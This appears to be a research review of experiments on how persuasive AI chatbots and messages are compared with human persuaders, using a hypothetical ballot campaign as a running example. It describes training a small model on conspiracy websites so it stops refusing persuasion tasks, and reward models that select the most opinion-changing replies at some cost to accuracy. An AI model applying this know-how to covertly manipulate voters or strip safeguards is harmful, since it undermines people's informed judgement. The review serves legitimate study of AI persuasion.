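Bandits have a further problem when an AI writes a new message for every reader, because no message gets enough readers to learn from. In *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025), the bandit avoids this by choosing a *type* of message, and a language model writes the text. In the version that *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026) describes, the bandit learns from every participant's 1-to-5 ratings of how helpful the messages were. According to the 2025 paper, people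 accepted these messages about as well as those from a language model working alone. Pooling reactions by type reduces the number of people needed only if the types differ reliably in their effects, and the features of campaign advertisements did not predict their effects from one election to the next. Helpfulness ratings are also weak evidence that anyone exercised more.

### Fast and slow outcomes

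The length of a test depends on how quickly researchers can recruit people and how long they wait for the outcome. Clicks arrive within moments, so the length of a headline test depends mostly on traffic. A news site with a million views a day could collect the 86,000 views needed to test two headlines in about two hours. A local paper with 5,000 views a day would need 17 days, and by then the story would be old.

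Surveys of immediate opinion take a day or so. Swayable's *Election ’24 Stories That Win* describes a test of Kamala Harris's launch advertisement that collected 3,043 responses in 24 hours, and Grow Progress' *Rapid Message Testing* offers results in the same time. At that rate, the test of two leaflets on 113,000 people would take over five weeks, though a firm could presumably recruit faster for a larger order if there were enough suitable people.

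Measuring lasting changes in opinion, or votes, takes much longer. To learn whether a message still has an effect after a month, researchers have to wait a month and get the same people to answer again, and to measure votes they have to wait for the election. The Center for Campaign Innovation, a Republican-aligned group, sent three kinds of mail to New Jersey voters who had voted in 2024 but not in the previous midterm election, and compared their turnout with that of a group sent no mail. The center's director, Eric Wilson, says in Campaigns & Elections' *How a Direct Mail Test in New Jersey Helped Sway Voters* that mail about keeping up a voting "streak" worked best. But 65% of the group without mail also voted, which he says made small effects harder to detect. At that level of turnout, the sample-size formula gives about 36,000 people per mailing to detect a one-point difference in turnout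 between two mailings. The campaign would also get the result too late to use it in that election.

If each new draft builds on the results of the last test, the rounds have to happen one after another, so slow outcomes limit how many a campaign can run. In a 90-day campaign, if an advertisement takes three weeks to produce and a day to test, there is time for four rounds. If AI cuts production to a few hours, a round might take two days, which leaves time for 45. But if the campaign measures opinions a month after people see each advertisement, it gets three rounds at most, however fast the AI writes. Recruiting ten times as many people would make each round more accurate but wouldn't allow more rounds. An adaptive test that has to wait a month for each batch of results would likewise take ten months to get through ten batches.

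When outcomes arrive quickly, the number of people again limits testing. Testing ten drafts on 717 people each for 45 rounds would take about 320,000 responses and cost about $800,000. A presidential campaign could afford that, but Measure B's supporters could not, and they would run out of town residents to test within the first few rounds.

Testers usually compromise by choosing messages based on a fast outcome and hoping that the slow outcome would put them in the same order. The orders did match for immediate and lasting opinion when the AI beat the human debaters. Clicks are a riskier way to judge persuasion because people click for many reasons. A headline such as "What is the town hiding about the cost of its buses?" might get more clicks than any other Measure B headline and still lose the campaign votes.

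## How persuasive is AI when nobody has tested its messages?

In the experiments available by May 2025, language models persuaded people about as well as human persuaders did. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. It measured each gap as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers, so that results from different scales could be averaged. The average was 0.02 in the AI's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30, the AI's lead is 0.6 points, with a confidence interval from 1.4 points behind people to 2.8 points ahead.

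The studies disagreed too much for this average to describe any of them well. About 76% of the variation between their estimates came from something other than sampling noise. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the subjects from vaccination to quiz questions. Seven comparisons used a single fixed message and five used a conversation. Some studies measured whether people changed their answers or opinions, while one only asked how effective people thought a message was, which doesn't show whether it persuaded them.

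Hölbling and colleagues found that the AI model, the format and the topic together accounted for 82% of the differences between studies. But they estimated five effects from 12 data points, and warn that the result may reflect overfitting. Their analysis also implies that, other things equal, GPT-3 models were more persuasive than GPT-4 models, which is hard to believe.

Two of the same researchers later helped build an AI system that does meta-analyses by itself, and gave it the same question. Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) report in *AutoSynthesis* that the system missed two of the seven original studies, added three others, and got an average of 0.14, or about 4 points on the same assumption. One of the added studies shouldn't have counted because it was about which messages people preferred. With so few studies, the average depends heavily on which ones are included, so the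 individual experiments are more informative.

### Can an untested text change anyone's mind?

A tie with human writers doesn't show that an AI's messages work, because the human messages might not work either. The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues provide a better test. Some participants read a 200-word message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 instead of chatting with the model. The reported gaps between messages and conversations suggest that each model's messages moved opinion by about 7 percentage points relative to the control group. These readers couldn't reply, so this result refutes the claim that AI cannot persuade without message testing.

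Some AI texts may not work. Dalmiere and colleagues had GPT-4 write texts on ten political issues, tailored to each reader's profile, and the texts moved people no more than neutral ones did (a difference of −0.01 standard deviations). The experiment had 835 people in five groups, so the margin of error on that comparison is up to about 0.2 standard deviations, and the experiment could have missed a modest effect. GPT-4 is also an old model. Still, a campaign that used those texts without checking them would have wasted its money without knowing it.

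### Paid persuaders and decided voters

Most of the early comparisons used human persuaders who had little reason to try. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders who were paid for results. People took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question, and earned money for correct answers. Some took it alone, and the rest chatted about each question with either a human or Claude, who had to steer them towards an answer the researchers had picked at random, right or wrong. Human persuaders earned a bonus when the quiz taker chose that answer. An earlier version of this study is one of the seven in the meta-analysis.

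Quiz takers chose the assigned answer 67.5% of the time when Claude argued for it and 59.9% when a human did. These figures overstate the persuasion, because people would have picked many of the same answers anyway. A better measure is the change in accuracy from the 70.2% scored by people who took the quiz alone. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when arguing for right answers and lowered it by 15.1 points when arguing for wrong ones. Human persuaders raised or lowered it by 7.8 points.

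Claude started about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about a point per question, mostly when it argued for wrong answers. Quiz takers who stayed confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed its advice less often afterwards (60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%). A single conversation may therefore overstate how well an AI would persuade an audience it addresses repeatedly. In a follow-up study, DeepSeek v3's overall lead over the first study's human persuaders was not statistically significant, though the model was better at misleading people.

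Voters in a national election are harder to persuade, because most have already chosen a side. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports experiments that randomly assigned people to chat with an AI that argued for one of two leading candidates. Participants rated their preference between the candidates on a 100-point scale.

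| Election | Participants | Gap between the two chatbots' groups |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 points |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 points |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 points |

The Canadian and Polish gaps cover only the participants whose chatbots received the standard instructions. All three gaps are between chatbots arguing for opposite sides, and there was no group without a persuasive chat. If both sides were equally persuasive, each moved voters by about 1.5 points in the United States and 5 points in Canada and Poland. The US effect would then be about twice that of a presidential advertisement, which takes far less of the voter's time. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the experiments, note that about a third of the effect remained a month later. According to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence*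 (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

Lin and colleagues also ran an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. This one had a control group, who talked to a chatbot that argued that cats are better than dogs. Among 99 strong opponents of the measure, the AI raised support by 14.8 points relative to the control group, though the true effect could be as low as 6 points. Among 209 strong supporters, it lowered support by 5.6 points. These effects were larger than in the presidential race, plausibly because voters had heard much less about psychedelics than about Donald Trump. Voters would probably also be easier to persuade on a measure like Measure B than in a presidential race.

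### AI against expert persuaders

The largest test of AI against skilled people is the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. Its four experiments ran between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, participants rated a UK policy position, chatted by text with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the position again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Participants weren't told whether their partner was human. The AI was one of six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

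| Human persuaders | Number | Their own effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 132 | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Laypeople selected in a tournament | 87 | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

The AI's own effect was therefore about 13 percentage points. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues for everyone and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The AI led on all ten issues, and no human persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

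The tournament itself used human feedback. The researchers had 1,154 laypeople hold 9,475 conversations over four rounds, and kept those who persuaded people most. The winners were 2.5 percentage points more persuasive than randomly chosen laypeople, probably partly because they had more practice and better pay. They still did much worse than an AI whose messages nobody had tested.

The human persuaders had no tested messages either. Until the second experiment, the researchers didn't tell any of them how much their conversations had persuaded people, and tournament players learned only whether they had advanced. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, so nobody could paste in a script that had done well elsewhere. The results show that AI can beat experts when neither has tested messages. A phone bank using the script that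 did best in a large test might do better than these debaters did.

The fourth experiment comes closer to comparing AI with people who had learned from feedback. The researchers hired 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors. Canvassers learn immediately whether an appeal has worked, and those in the third experiment, who came from a UK firm, had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Participants chatted with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

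Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence, a gap of 14.7 pence (confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1). The claim that the AI was more than three times as effective is less certain, because the canvassers' effect could be anything from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The gap was 10.8 pence in an earlier version of the paper, as Clark reported in *Import AI 462*. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations.

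The canvassers lost by a wide margin despite years of repeated feedback. But they had presumably got most of that feedback in person, where a smile or a pause can matter, and some of what they had learned may be useless in a text chat.

### Did feedback help the debaters?

In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. The coaching tool showed them their old conversations, marked with how much each one had changed the other person's view. They could also see what the AI would have said at any point, read the AI's instructions, and chat with it. They then argued the same issues again for the same prizes.

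The debaters changed how they argued, writing 19% more words per message and making 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5). The AI's lead over them, measured within each experiment, fell from 6.0 to 4.1 percentage points, but roughly half of that drop occurred because the AI's own effect was slightly lower.

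If the debaters had lost mainly because they lacked feedback, coaching should have closed more of the gap. The gain of only 1.0 pp is therefore fairly strong evidence that a lack of feedback was not the main problem for people in their position. It is much weaker evidence that feedback is useless, partly because the interval includes a gain of 2.5 pp, which would be well worth having. The study also had no group of debaters who came back without coaching, so the 1.0 pp includes any effect of extra practice or of having already argued the same issues.

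The feedback was also too noisy for a single debater to learn much from it. Each debater had held about 18 conversations in the first experiment. Suppose one of them had told a personal story in half of those and wanted to know whether it helped. If people's final ratings had a standard deviation of 15 points after adjusting for their initial ratings, the difference between the two sets of nine conversations would have a standard error of about 7 points, so a 2-point effect would be too small to detect. A developer can learn more by pooling conversations. The standard error would be 0.9 points with all 1,030 of the debaters' conversations, and about 0.13 points with the 56,283 conversations that trained the reward model in the 2025 experiments.

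Seeing what the AI would have said also doesn't help debaters much if they don't have time to type it. Before coaching, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies that averaged 54 words. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second.

### What happens when the AI has to write like a person?

To test this limit, the researchers instructed some of the AIs to write messages of about 51 words and delayed each reply by about 92 seconds to match the debaters' pace. The AI's persuasive effect fell by 4.2 percentage points, matching that of the coached debaters (difference 0.0 points, confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

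The AI's lead over the best-prepared humans depended on how much it could write and how fast. Models have this advantage without being tested on an audience, and it outweighed everything the debaters had learned about their own performance. Even the limited AI, whose messages nobody had tested, tied with champions who had just studied their results.

But there is no sign that the AI had found more persuasive things to say than people had. Under equal limits, its words and arguments were about as persuasive as a good debater's. A system with superhuman insight into what persuades people should have done better even under those limits.

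Many kinds of persuasion hold everyone to the same length, such as a 30-second advertisement or a two-sided leaflet. In those formats an AI can't win by supplying more material, so it has to pick the right material, and message testing helps with that. The AI's lead in chats is therefore a poor guide to how far ahead it would be with a Measure B leaflet.

The limited AI's messages were both short and slow, so the experiment can't separate the effects of length and speed. The AI was also still instructed to argue with information, which may suit long messages better than short ones. An AI that had been tested within these limits might have found a better approach.

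Hackenburg and colleagues think the volume of factual claims explains most of the AI's lead. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation, and the limited AI made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims alone predicted the effects less well. In the quiz experiment, Claude also wrote more than the human persuaders, about 70 words per chat compared with their 14.

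The explanation is probably incomplete, since the researchers didn't vary the number of claims on its own. The coached debaters made only about five claims per conversation, yet they did as well as the limited AI, which made 12. Either the debaters persuaded people more with each claim, or the long waits reduced people's goodwill toward the AI.

### How much human feedback was already in the AI?

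The AI in these experiments had already benefited from human feedback. Its instruction to supply facts and evidence came from the 2025 experiments, and its general post-training used people's ratings. The donation experiment relied on earlier results even more. The researchers picked Claude Opus 4.6 because it had been the most persuasive model so far, and told it to explain what a donation would achieve because that approach had moved people to act in a previous study. Choosing a model and a strategy by their measured effects is a form of testing, even if nobody tests the individual messages.

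The instruction seems to be useful but not essential, since models in the 2025 experiments kept nearly four-fifths of their effect without it. Lin and colleagues made a similar comparison in Poland. They normally instructed the AI to take a respectful, fact-based approach and use analogies and compelling arguments. A shorter version of the instructions gave it little more than its goal and some information about the voter. The gap between the two candidates' chatbots was 8.1 points with the shorter version and 9.9 with the standard one. The difference was not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a loss of several points.

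The models used similar strategies under both sets of instructions, though they told fewer stories under the shorter set. They apparently used facts without being told to. When the researchers forbade facts and evidence, the gap fell to 2.2 points. An AI can therefore find a good strategy without anyone choosing it from experimental results, though its training may have included people's ratings of which answers they found informative.

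Post-training is harder to remove, because a model that has learned only from general text tends to continue a prompt rather than hold a conversation. The closest test is in the 2025 experiments, where Hackenburg and colleagues taught several open models to chat by having them imitate 100,000 example dialogues, with no human ratings at that stage. One of these models, the small Llama 3.1 8B, had an effect of about 6 pp before any training in persuasion. Human ratings still contributed indirectly, because the dialogues were written by ChatGPT, which had been trained partly on people's ratings.

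## Do a listener's replies take the place of testing?

Most of the AIs that beat human persuaders did so in conversation. Nobody had tested their messages, but the AIs could read a listener's objections before writing the next one. The Measure B chatbot can answer a resident's particular objection, while a leaflet that never mentions it leaves her unconvinced, even if it did best in a test on thousands of her neighbours.

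A reply arrives within seconds, much sooner than the results of a survey test, but it comes from only one person and has no comparison group. If the resident writes "fair point", she may have changed her mind or may just be polite, and the chatbot can't find out how she would have responded to a different argument. Her reply also doesn't show whether she will still agree on election day. An ordinary chatbot carries nothing from her conversation into the next resident's, so the campaign learns from her replies only if somebody keeps and studies them.

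Replies could replace testing if answering each person's objections persuaded people about as much as finding the best single message for everyone.

### Is a conversation more persuasive than a fixed text?

The most precise comparison comes from three experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran between December 2024 and May 2025, in which 19 models argued for 707 political positions. The experiments had 42,357 different participants, or 76,977 if people are counted once for each experiment they joined. Participants gave an initial rating and explained their view in writing. The researchers then randomly assigned the model, one of eight persuasion strategies, and whether the model would receive personal information. Conversations could last two to ten turns, and averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

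In two of the experiments, the researchers also compared conversations with 200-word messages by the same model.

| Model | Effect of the fixed message | Extra effect of a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.1 pp | 2.94 pp |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.9 pp | 3.60 pp |

The paper gives these increases as 41% and 52%. The first percentage doesn't match the other figures, since 2.94 is 48% of 6.1, but either way a conversation was roughly one and a half times as persuasive as a text.

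That is about as much as a campaign could hope to gain from testing. In Swayable's archive, perfectly testing three advertisements and keeping the best would raise the average effect by 33% to 57%, depending on the election. The settings are very different, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, a campaign that turned its leaflet into a chatbot could plausibly gain as much immediate persuasion as one that tested three leaflets, if people were willing to chat.

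The advantage doesn't seem to last. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants in the first experiment for their opinions again a month later. Each participant had held two conversations, and 36% of GPT-4o's effect remained from the first and 42% from the second. The fixed message lost less of its effect:

| | Immediately | One month later |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o | 8.8 pp | 3.2 pp |
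| Fixed message by GPT-4o | 6.1 pp | 3.0 pp |

The conversation's lead over the text fell from 2.7 to 0.2 percentage points, a statistically significant drop (p = 0.02). The later lead has a margin of error of up to 1.8 points, so the true lead could still be large enough to matter. The data can't rule out a lead of about 1.4 points, which is what would remain if the extra effect of talking had faded at the same rate as the effect of the text. But these results are not good evidence that a chatbot would win a campaign more votes than a short text by the same model if the campaign reached voters a month before the election.

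### How much does it help to know the listener?

A persuader who could learn about listeners in advance might not need their replies. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of giving the AI this information:

- They added the person's initial rating and written explanation to the prompt.
- They trained models on past conversations, about half of which came with those details and nine others, such as age, education and party.
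- They gave the same information to a reward model, which chose among the AI's possible replies.

On average, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points. No method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

These figures probably understate the value of knowing the listener, because models that weren't given personal information could learn much of it during the conversation. The extra 0.43 pp reflects only the benefit of having the information from the start.

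A fixed message avoids this problem because the AI can't learn anything more about the reader. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 3,681 Americans in May 2024, one on immigration and one on schools. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing position. Some people read a generic message, and others read one tailored to their characteristics and views. The tailored messages were not significantly more persuasive. The experiments could detect differences of about two percentage points, so a large benefit from tailoring is unlikely, but they could easily have missed a gain of half a point.

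The best-known evidence for a large benefit is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). Participants debated either another person or GPT-4, and in some debates the opponent received basic facts about them, such as their age, education and political affiliation. GPT-4 with these facts had just over 80% higher odds of moving people towards its side than human debaters without them. An 80% increase in odds turns a 50% chance into a 64% chance.

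This result conflicts with the 2025 experiments less than it seems to. The 80% figure combines the effects of replacing a human with GPT-4 and adding personal information. GPT-4 did somewhat better than the human debaters even without the information, though the difference was not statistically significant, so the information accounts for only part of the increase. The estimate is also very imprecise, with a confidence interval from about 26% to 161%, because the experiment had fewer than 1,000 participants split across several conditions.

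The format may also explain some of the gap between the studies, but chance probably explains more. Salvi and colleagues held timed debates with an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion, so GPT-4 had few chances to learn about its opponent and might have benefited more from having personal information in advance. But a fixed message gives the AI no chance to learn, and Argyle and colleagues found that tailoring one still didn't help noticeably. The much larger experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are a better guide to how much personal information usually adds.

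Tailoring helps only if different people respond best to different arguments. Suppose half of a town drives and half takes the bus. An argument about traffic moves drivers by 3 points and bus riders by 1, and an argument about evening services does the reverse. Using either argument on everyone moves people by an average of 2 points, while giving each half its better argument moves them by 3. If the effects were 2.2 and 1.8 instead, tailoring would gain only 0.2 points. Hackenburg and colleagues think their small gain from tailoring supports theories in which people respond to messages in similar ways. If so, a listener's replies have limited value for finding out which argument suits them, though they can still reveal an objection the AI would not have thought to answer.

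### Do the replies cause the advantage?

A conversation differs from a 200-word text in more than the AI's ability to adapt. It takes about nine minutes, while most people can read the text in about one. A listener who spends that long typing about a policy may think up their own reasons to support it, or may feel awkward about disagreeing with a helpful partner. Neither effect requires the AI to use anything the listener says.

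Conversations can also include more factual claims than a fixed message, but this seems to explain only part of GPT-4o's lead. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the eight strategies and estimated that each additional claim was associated with 0.30 pp more persuasion. In the second round of conversations in their first experiment, GPT-4o made about three claims per conversation. At that rate, three claims would account for 0.9 pp, less than a third of the lead, and the fixed message presumably contained some claims too, which would make the difference smaller. The number of claims could explain more of GPT-4.5's lead, because that model added far more claims than GPT-4o did when told to use facts and evidence.

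Argyle and colleagues kept the arguments more similar. They tested the two kinds of fixed message alongside a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued directly for its position. One-sentence summaries of GPT-4's main arguments were much the same for the messages and the conversations. The conversations were about as persuasive as a single generic message, and the experiments should have detected a three-point advantage for the conversations. This suggests that replies add little when the arguments stay the same. But the exchanges lasted a few minutes at most, so the AI had less time to answer objections than in the 2025 experiments. GPT-4 is also an older model and may have been worse at answering them.

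Another of their conditions depended even more on what listeners said. GPT-4 held a motivational interview, a counselling technique that uses questions to help people find their own reasons to change. It offered no new arguments and responded to whatever the listener brought up. This was often the least persuasive approach, and on immigration it had no detectable effect. Models in the 2025 experiments also did worse when told to draw out the listener's views before arguing. So adapting to replies doesn't persuade well by itself, though it may still help an AI that also has arguments to make.

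The meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues also found no significant difference between conversations and single messages, but it is less relevant here because it measured the AI's lead over human persuaders, which would stay the same if conversation helped both equally.

*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) came closer to isolating the effect of adaptation. In an August 2025 experiment on US immigration policy, 277 people read a fixed list of arguments and 287 chatted with GPT-4o, which had the same list and could choose from it. Others chatted with a person who had seen the list and would earn $1 for changing the participant's opinion. The aim in every case was to move people towards the middle of a seven-point scale.

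All three approaches reduced polarisation by roughly 10 percentage points, with no significant differences between them. Some of that change might have happened anyway, because Walter recruited only people who started away from the middle and had no untreated group in this experiment, but this doesn't affect the comparison between chat and text. The small sample is a bigger problem. On a 100-point scale, with a standard deviation of 15 after adjusting for initial opinions, a study needs about 390 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point lead. Walter's result makes a very large benefit from replies unlikely, but it is compatible with the lead that Hackenburg and colleagues measured.

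Participants in Walter's experiment enjoyed the AI chats more and felt that the AI had addressed their concerns better. Yet people who felt this way didn't change their opinions more than others who reported similar learning and trust in the source. This is only a correlation, but it is what we would expect if the content of the arguments mattered more than their fit with each listener. The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues also suggests this. When the AI had to write short, slow messages, it could still respond to everything people said, but it lost about a third of its effect.

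A cleaner experiment would give everyone a chat of the same length and change only whether the AI used the replies. In one group, the AI would read each reply before writing its next message. In the other, it would send messages written for an earlier participant with a similar initial opinion, so both groups would receive about the same number of words and claims. Listeners would notice if the AI ignored them completely, so in the second group it could add a sentence acknowledging each reply without changing its argument. With a standard deviation of 15, the researchers would need about 3,500 people per group to detect a one-point difference, and more to measure the difference again after a month. Given what Argyle and Walter found, the benefit of adapting to replies is probably smaller than the three-point gap between conversation and text.

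## How much does training on people's reactions add?

If the Measure B campaign records its chatbot's conversations and how much each one changed the resident's opinion, a developer can use those records to improve the chatbot. The developer then doesn't need to test each new message separately.

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues reused people's reactions in three ways. They looked for the most persuasive instruction, trained models to copy the most successful conversations, and trained a separate model to choose between possible replies.

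### Finding the best instruction

Finding a good instruction is the simplest way to reuse feedback, because the developer doesn't have to train anything. Hackenburg and colleagues compared seven strategies with a basic instruction that only told the AI to be as persuasive as it could.

| Instruction | Effect compared with the basic instruction |
|---|---|
| Give facts and evidence | +2.29 pp |
| Mix any of the other strategies | +1.37 pp |
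| Argue like a professional debater | +1.26 pp |
| Show that other people agree | +0.04 pp |
| Tell stories | −0.02 pp |
| Appeal to the listener's moral values | −0.78 pp |
| Draw out the listener's views before arguing | −1.53 pp |

Instructing the AI to give facts raised the average effect by 27%. The least effective instruction was based on deep canvassing, a technique researchers had already tried in door-to-door campaigns. A developer who chose it for its reputation would have done worse than one who gave the AI no strategy.

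The second row of the table suggests that people's reactions gave the researchers information that the models lacked or didn't use. Models with that instruction had descriptions of all the other strategies and could switch between them freely. If they had been able to predict what would work on each listener, they should have been at least as persuasive as models that had to use facts. Instead, they were nearly a percentage point less persuasive.

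In the first round, with about 2,800 conversations per instruction, the debating instruction was 0.56 pp ahead of the facts instruction. That lead could easily be due to chance, and the facts instruction came first in all three later rounds. But the models may also have mattered, because many of those in the first round were small and may have had fewer facts to offer. In the last experiment, GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o benefited more from the facts instruction than the older GPT-4o did. People's reactions to an old model may therefore be a poor guide to the best strategy for a new one.

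### Why did copying successful conversations add so little?

To select persuasive conversations for training, Hackenburg and colleagues first discarded those by the six weakest models. They then predicted each remaining participant's final opinion from their initial opinion, the issue and their personal characteristics, and kept the quarter of conversations in which the final opinion exceeded the prediction by the most. They trained two open models, which anyone can download and modify, to write like the AI in 9,270 of these conversations. The training raised the persuasive effect by only 0.26 percentage points (confidence interval −0.17 to 0.69), so it may have had no effect.

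Noise probably explains much of this failure. The standard errors in the experiments imply that people's final opinions had a standard deviation of about 16 points after adjusting for their initial opinions. Suppose the true persuasiveness of the conversations had a standard deviation of 2 points. The best-scoring quarter would then score 20 points above prediction on average, but would actually be only 0.3 points more persuasive than the rest. Nearly all of their apparent success would come from listeners who changed their minds for other reasons. Even copying these conversations perfectly would add about as little persuasiveness as the researchers measured.

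Dalmiere and colleagues' study of successive training stages seems to give a more encouraging result. The researchers started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, that other developers had modified to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to make texts more persuasive, so they trained it on conspiracy websites until it complied. They then trained a copy of it on claims and supporting arguments published by the AI company Anthropic. The copy's texts changed readers' opinions by 0.30 standard deviations more than texts by the model without this extra training did, with a margin of error of about 0.2.

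But this stage of training didn't use people's reactions. Anthropic's data included people's ratings from before and after they read each argument, but Dalmiere and colleagues kept only the claims and arguments. Some of the improvement may have come from the model learning to write a proper argument after its training on conspiracy websites.

The researchers used the ratings in the next stage of training. They paired arguments for the same claim when one had changed a rating by over two points more than the other. They then used preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to produce the better text in each pair and less likely to produce the worse one. This added only 0.03 standard deviations, again with a margin of about 0.2. A modest gain is still possible, but the results from these 835 people give no sign that the reactions added anything beyond the arguments themselves.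 The pairs came from the same data as the previous stage, so there may have been little left to learn from them. They were also noisy, because a large change in one reader's rating doesn't prove that the argument was good.

### Choosing replies with a reward model

A reward model can learn from failures as well as successes, and luck averages out over many conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues trained one on 56,283 conversations from their first experiment. At every turn, a version of GPT-4o learned to predict from the conversation so far how persuaded the listener would be at the end. They also trained it to predict the listener's next reply and their ratings of the conversation, to reduce the risk that it would fit quirks of the training data.

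In the later experiments, the persuading model wrote 12 or 20 possible replies to each message from a participant, and the system sent the one the reward model scored highest. If a resident told a Measure B chatbot built this way that she never took the bus, it might draft replies about parking, night-shift nurses and the cost per household, then choose one during the conversation without showing anyone the rest.

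| Model | Drafts per reply | Effect without reward model | Effect with reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (open) | 12 | 5.93 pp | 8.97 pp |
| Llama 3.1 405B (open) | 12 | 7.64 pp | 9.76 pp |
| GPT-3.5 | 12 | 8.38 pp | 8.09 pp |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 12 | 8.55 pp | 8.40 pp |
| GPT-4.5 | 12 | 11.44 pp | 11.50 pp |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 20 | 8.62 pp | 8.89 pp |
| Grok-3 | 20 | 9.05 pp | 9.66 pp |
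| GPT-4.5 | 20 | 10.51 pp | 11.78 pp |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 20 | 11.76 pp | 12.74 pp |

The reward model raised the persuasiveness of the two open models by an average of 2.32 pp, including the versions that had been through the copying stage. By the researchers' estimate of how persuasion grows with model size, an open model would need about 18 times as much computing power in its initial training to gain that much. The commercial models in the other rows gained an average of 0.63 pp (confidence interval 0.21 to 1.05).

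These gains may overstate the contribution of people's reactions. With the reward model, the AI wrote at least 12 replies for a second model to choose from, instead of sending the only one it wrote. An ordinary GPT-4o, not trained on records of persuasion, might also have chosen better replies than random selection would. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test this, so the experiments measure the effect of the whole procedure, not of training on the 56,283 conversations alone.

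### Why did the commercial models gain less?

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that extensive post-training by developers makes a model's replies more alike, which leaves the reward model less variety to choose from. This is consistent with message testing, where picking the best of several drafts helps less when the drafts are similar.

The reward model could choose only between replies written under the same instruction. The researchers think the gain would probably have been larger if the replies had differed more, for example if some had told stories and others had listed facts.

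A limit on how far people can be persuaded in one chat is a less likely explanation. Such a limit would leave the most persuasive models the least room to improve, but in the last experiment the two most persuasive models gained the most, while GPT-3.5, the least persuasive commercial model in the table, gained nothing. The figures for individual models are noisy, so this pattern could be due to chance.

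The reward model led the open models to supply more facts, as commercial models already did, but this explains only a small part of the gain. It raised the number of factual claims in the open models' conversations by 1.15. At the estimated 0.30 percentage points per claim, that accounts for about 0.35 points of the gain, or less than a sixth. Unless the estimate per claim is much too low, the rest must have come from something else about the chosen replies.

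Training on recorded reactions made much less difference to models that were already well trained. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o's post-training raised its persuasive effect over five times as much as training on reactions did, although OpenAI presumably wasn't trying to make it better at changing opinions on British politics.

### Can a small group build a persuasive AI this way?

The reward model raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a good laptop, from about 6 to 9 pp. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards that developers put on commercial models.

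The experiment supports only part of this conclusion, because the small model didn't work alone. A fine-tuned GPT-4o read all 12 drafts before every reply, and it ran on OpenAI's service. OpenAI could have cut off a user who was using it for fraud or a covert campaign. To avoid depending on OpenAI, a group would have to train its own reward model from an open model. A large open model might work nearly as well, but the researchers didn't try one.

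The group would also need the recorded conversations, which cost money to collect. If someone released a good reward model that anyone could download, both obstacles would disappear.

### Does this training make AI less accurate?

A reward model trained only on changes of opinion gives high scores to whatever changes opinions, whether or not it is true. Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI with web search check the factual claims from their experiments, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). Using the reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points in the open models but caused no reliable loss in the commercial ones. Training the open models to copy successful conversations raised their accuracy by 4.89 points, probably because most of those conversations came from larger models that made fewer mistakes.

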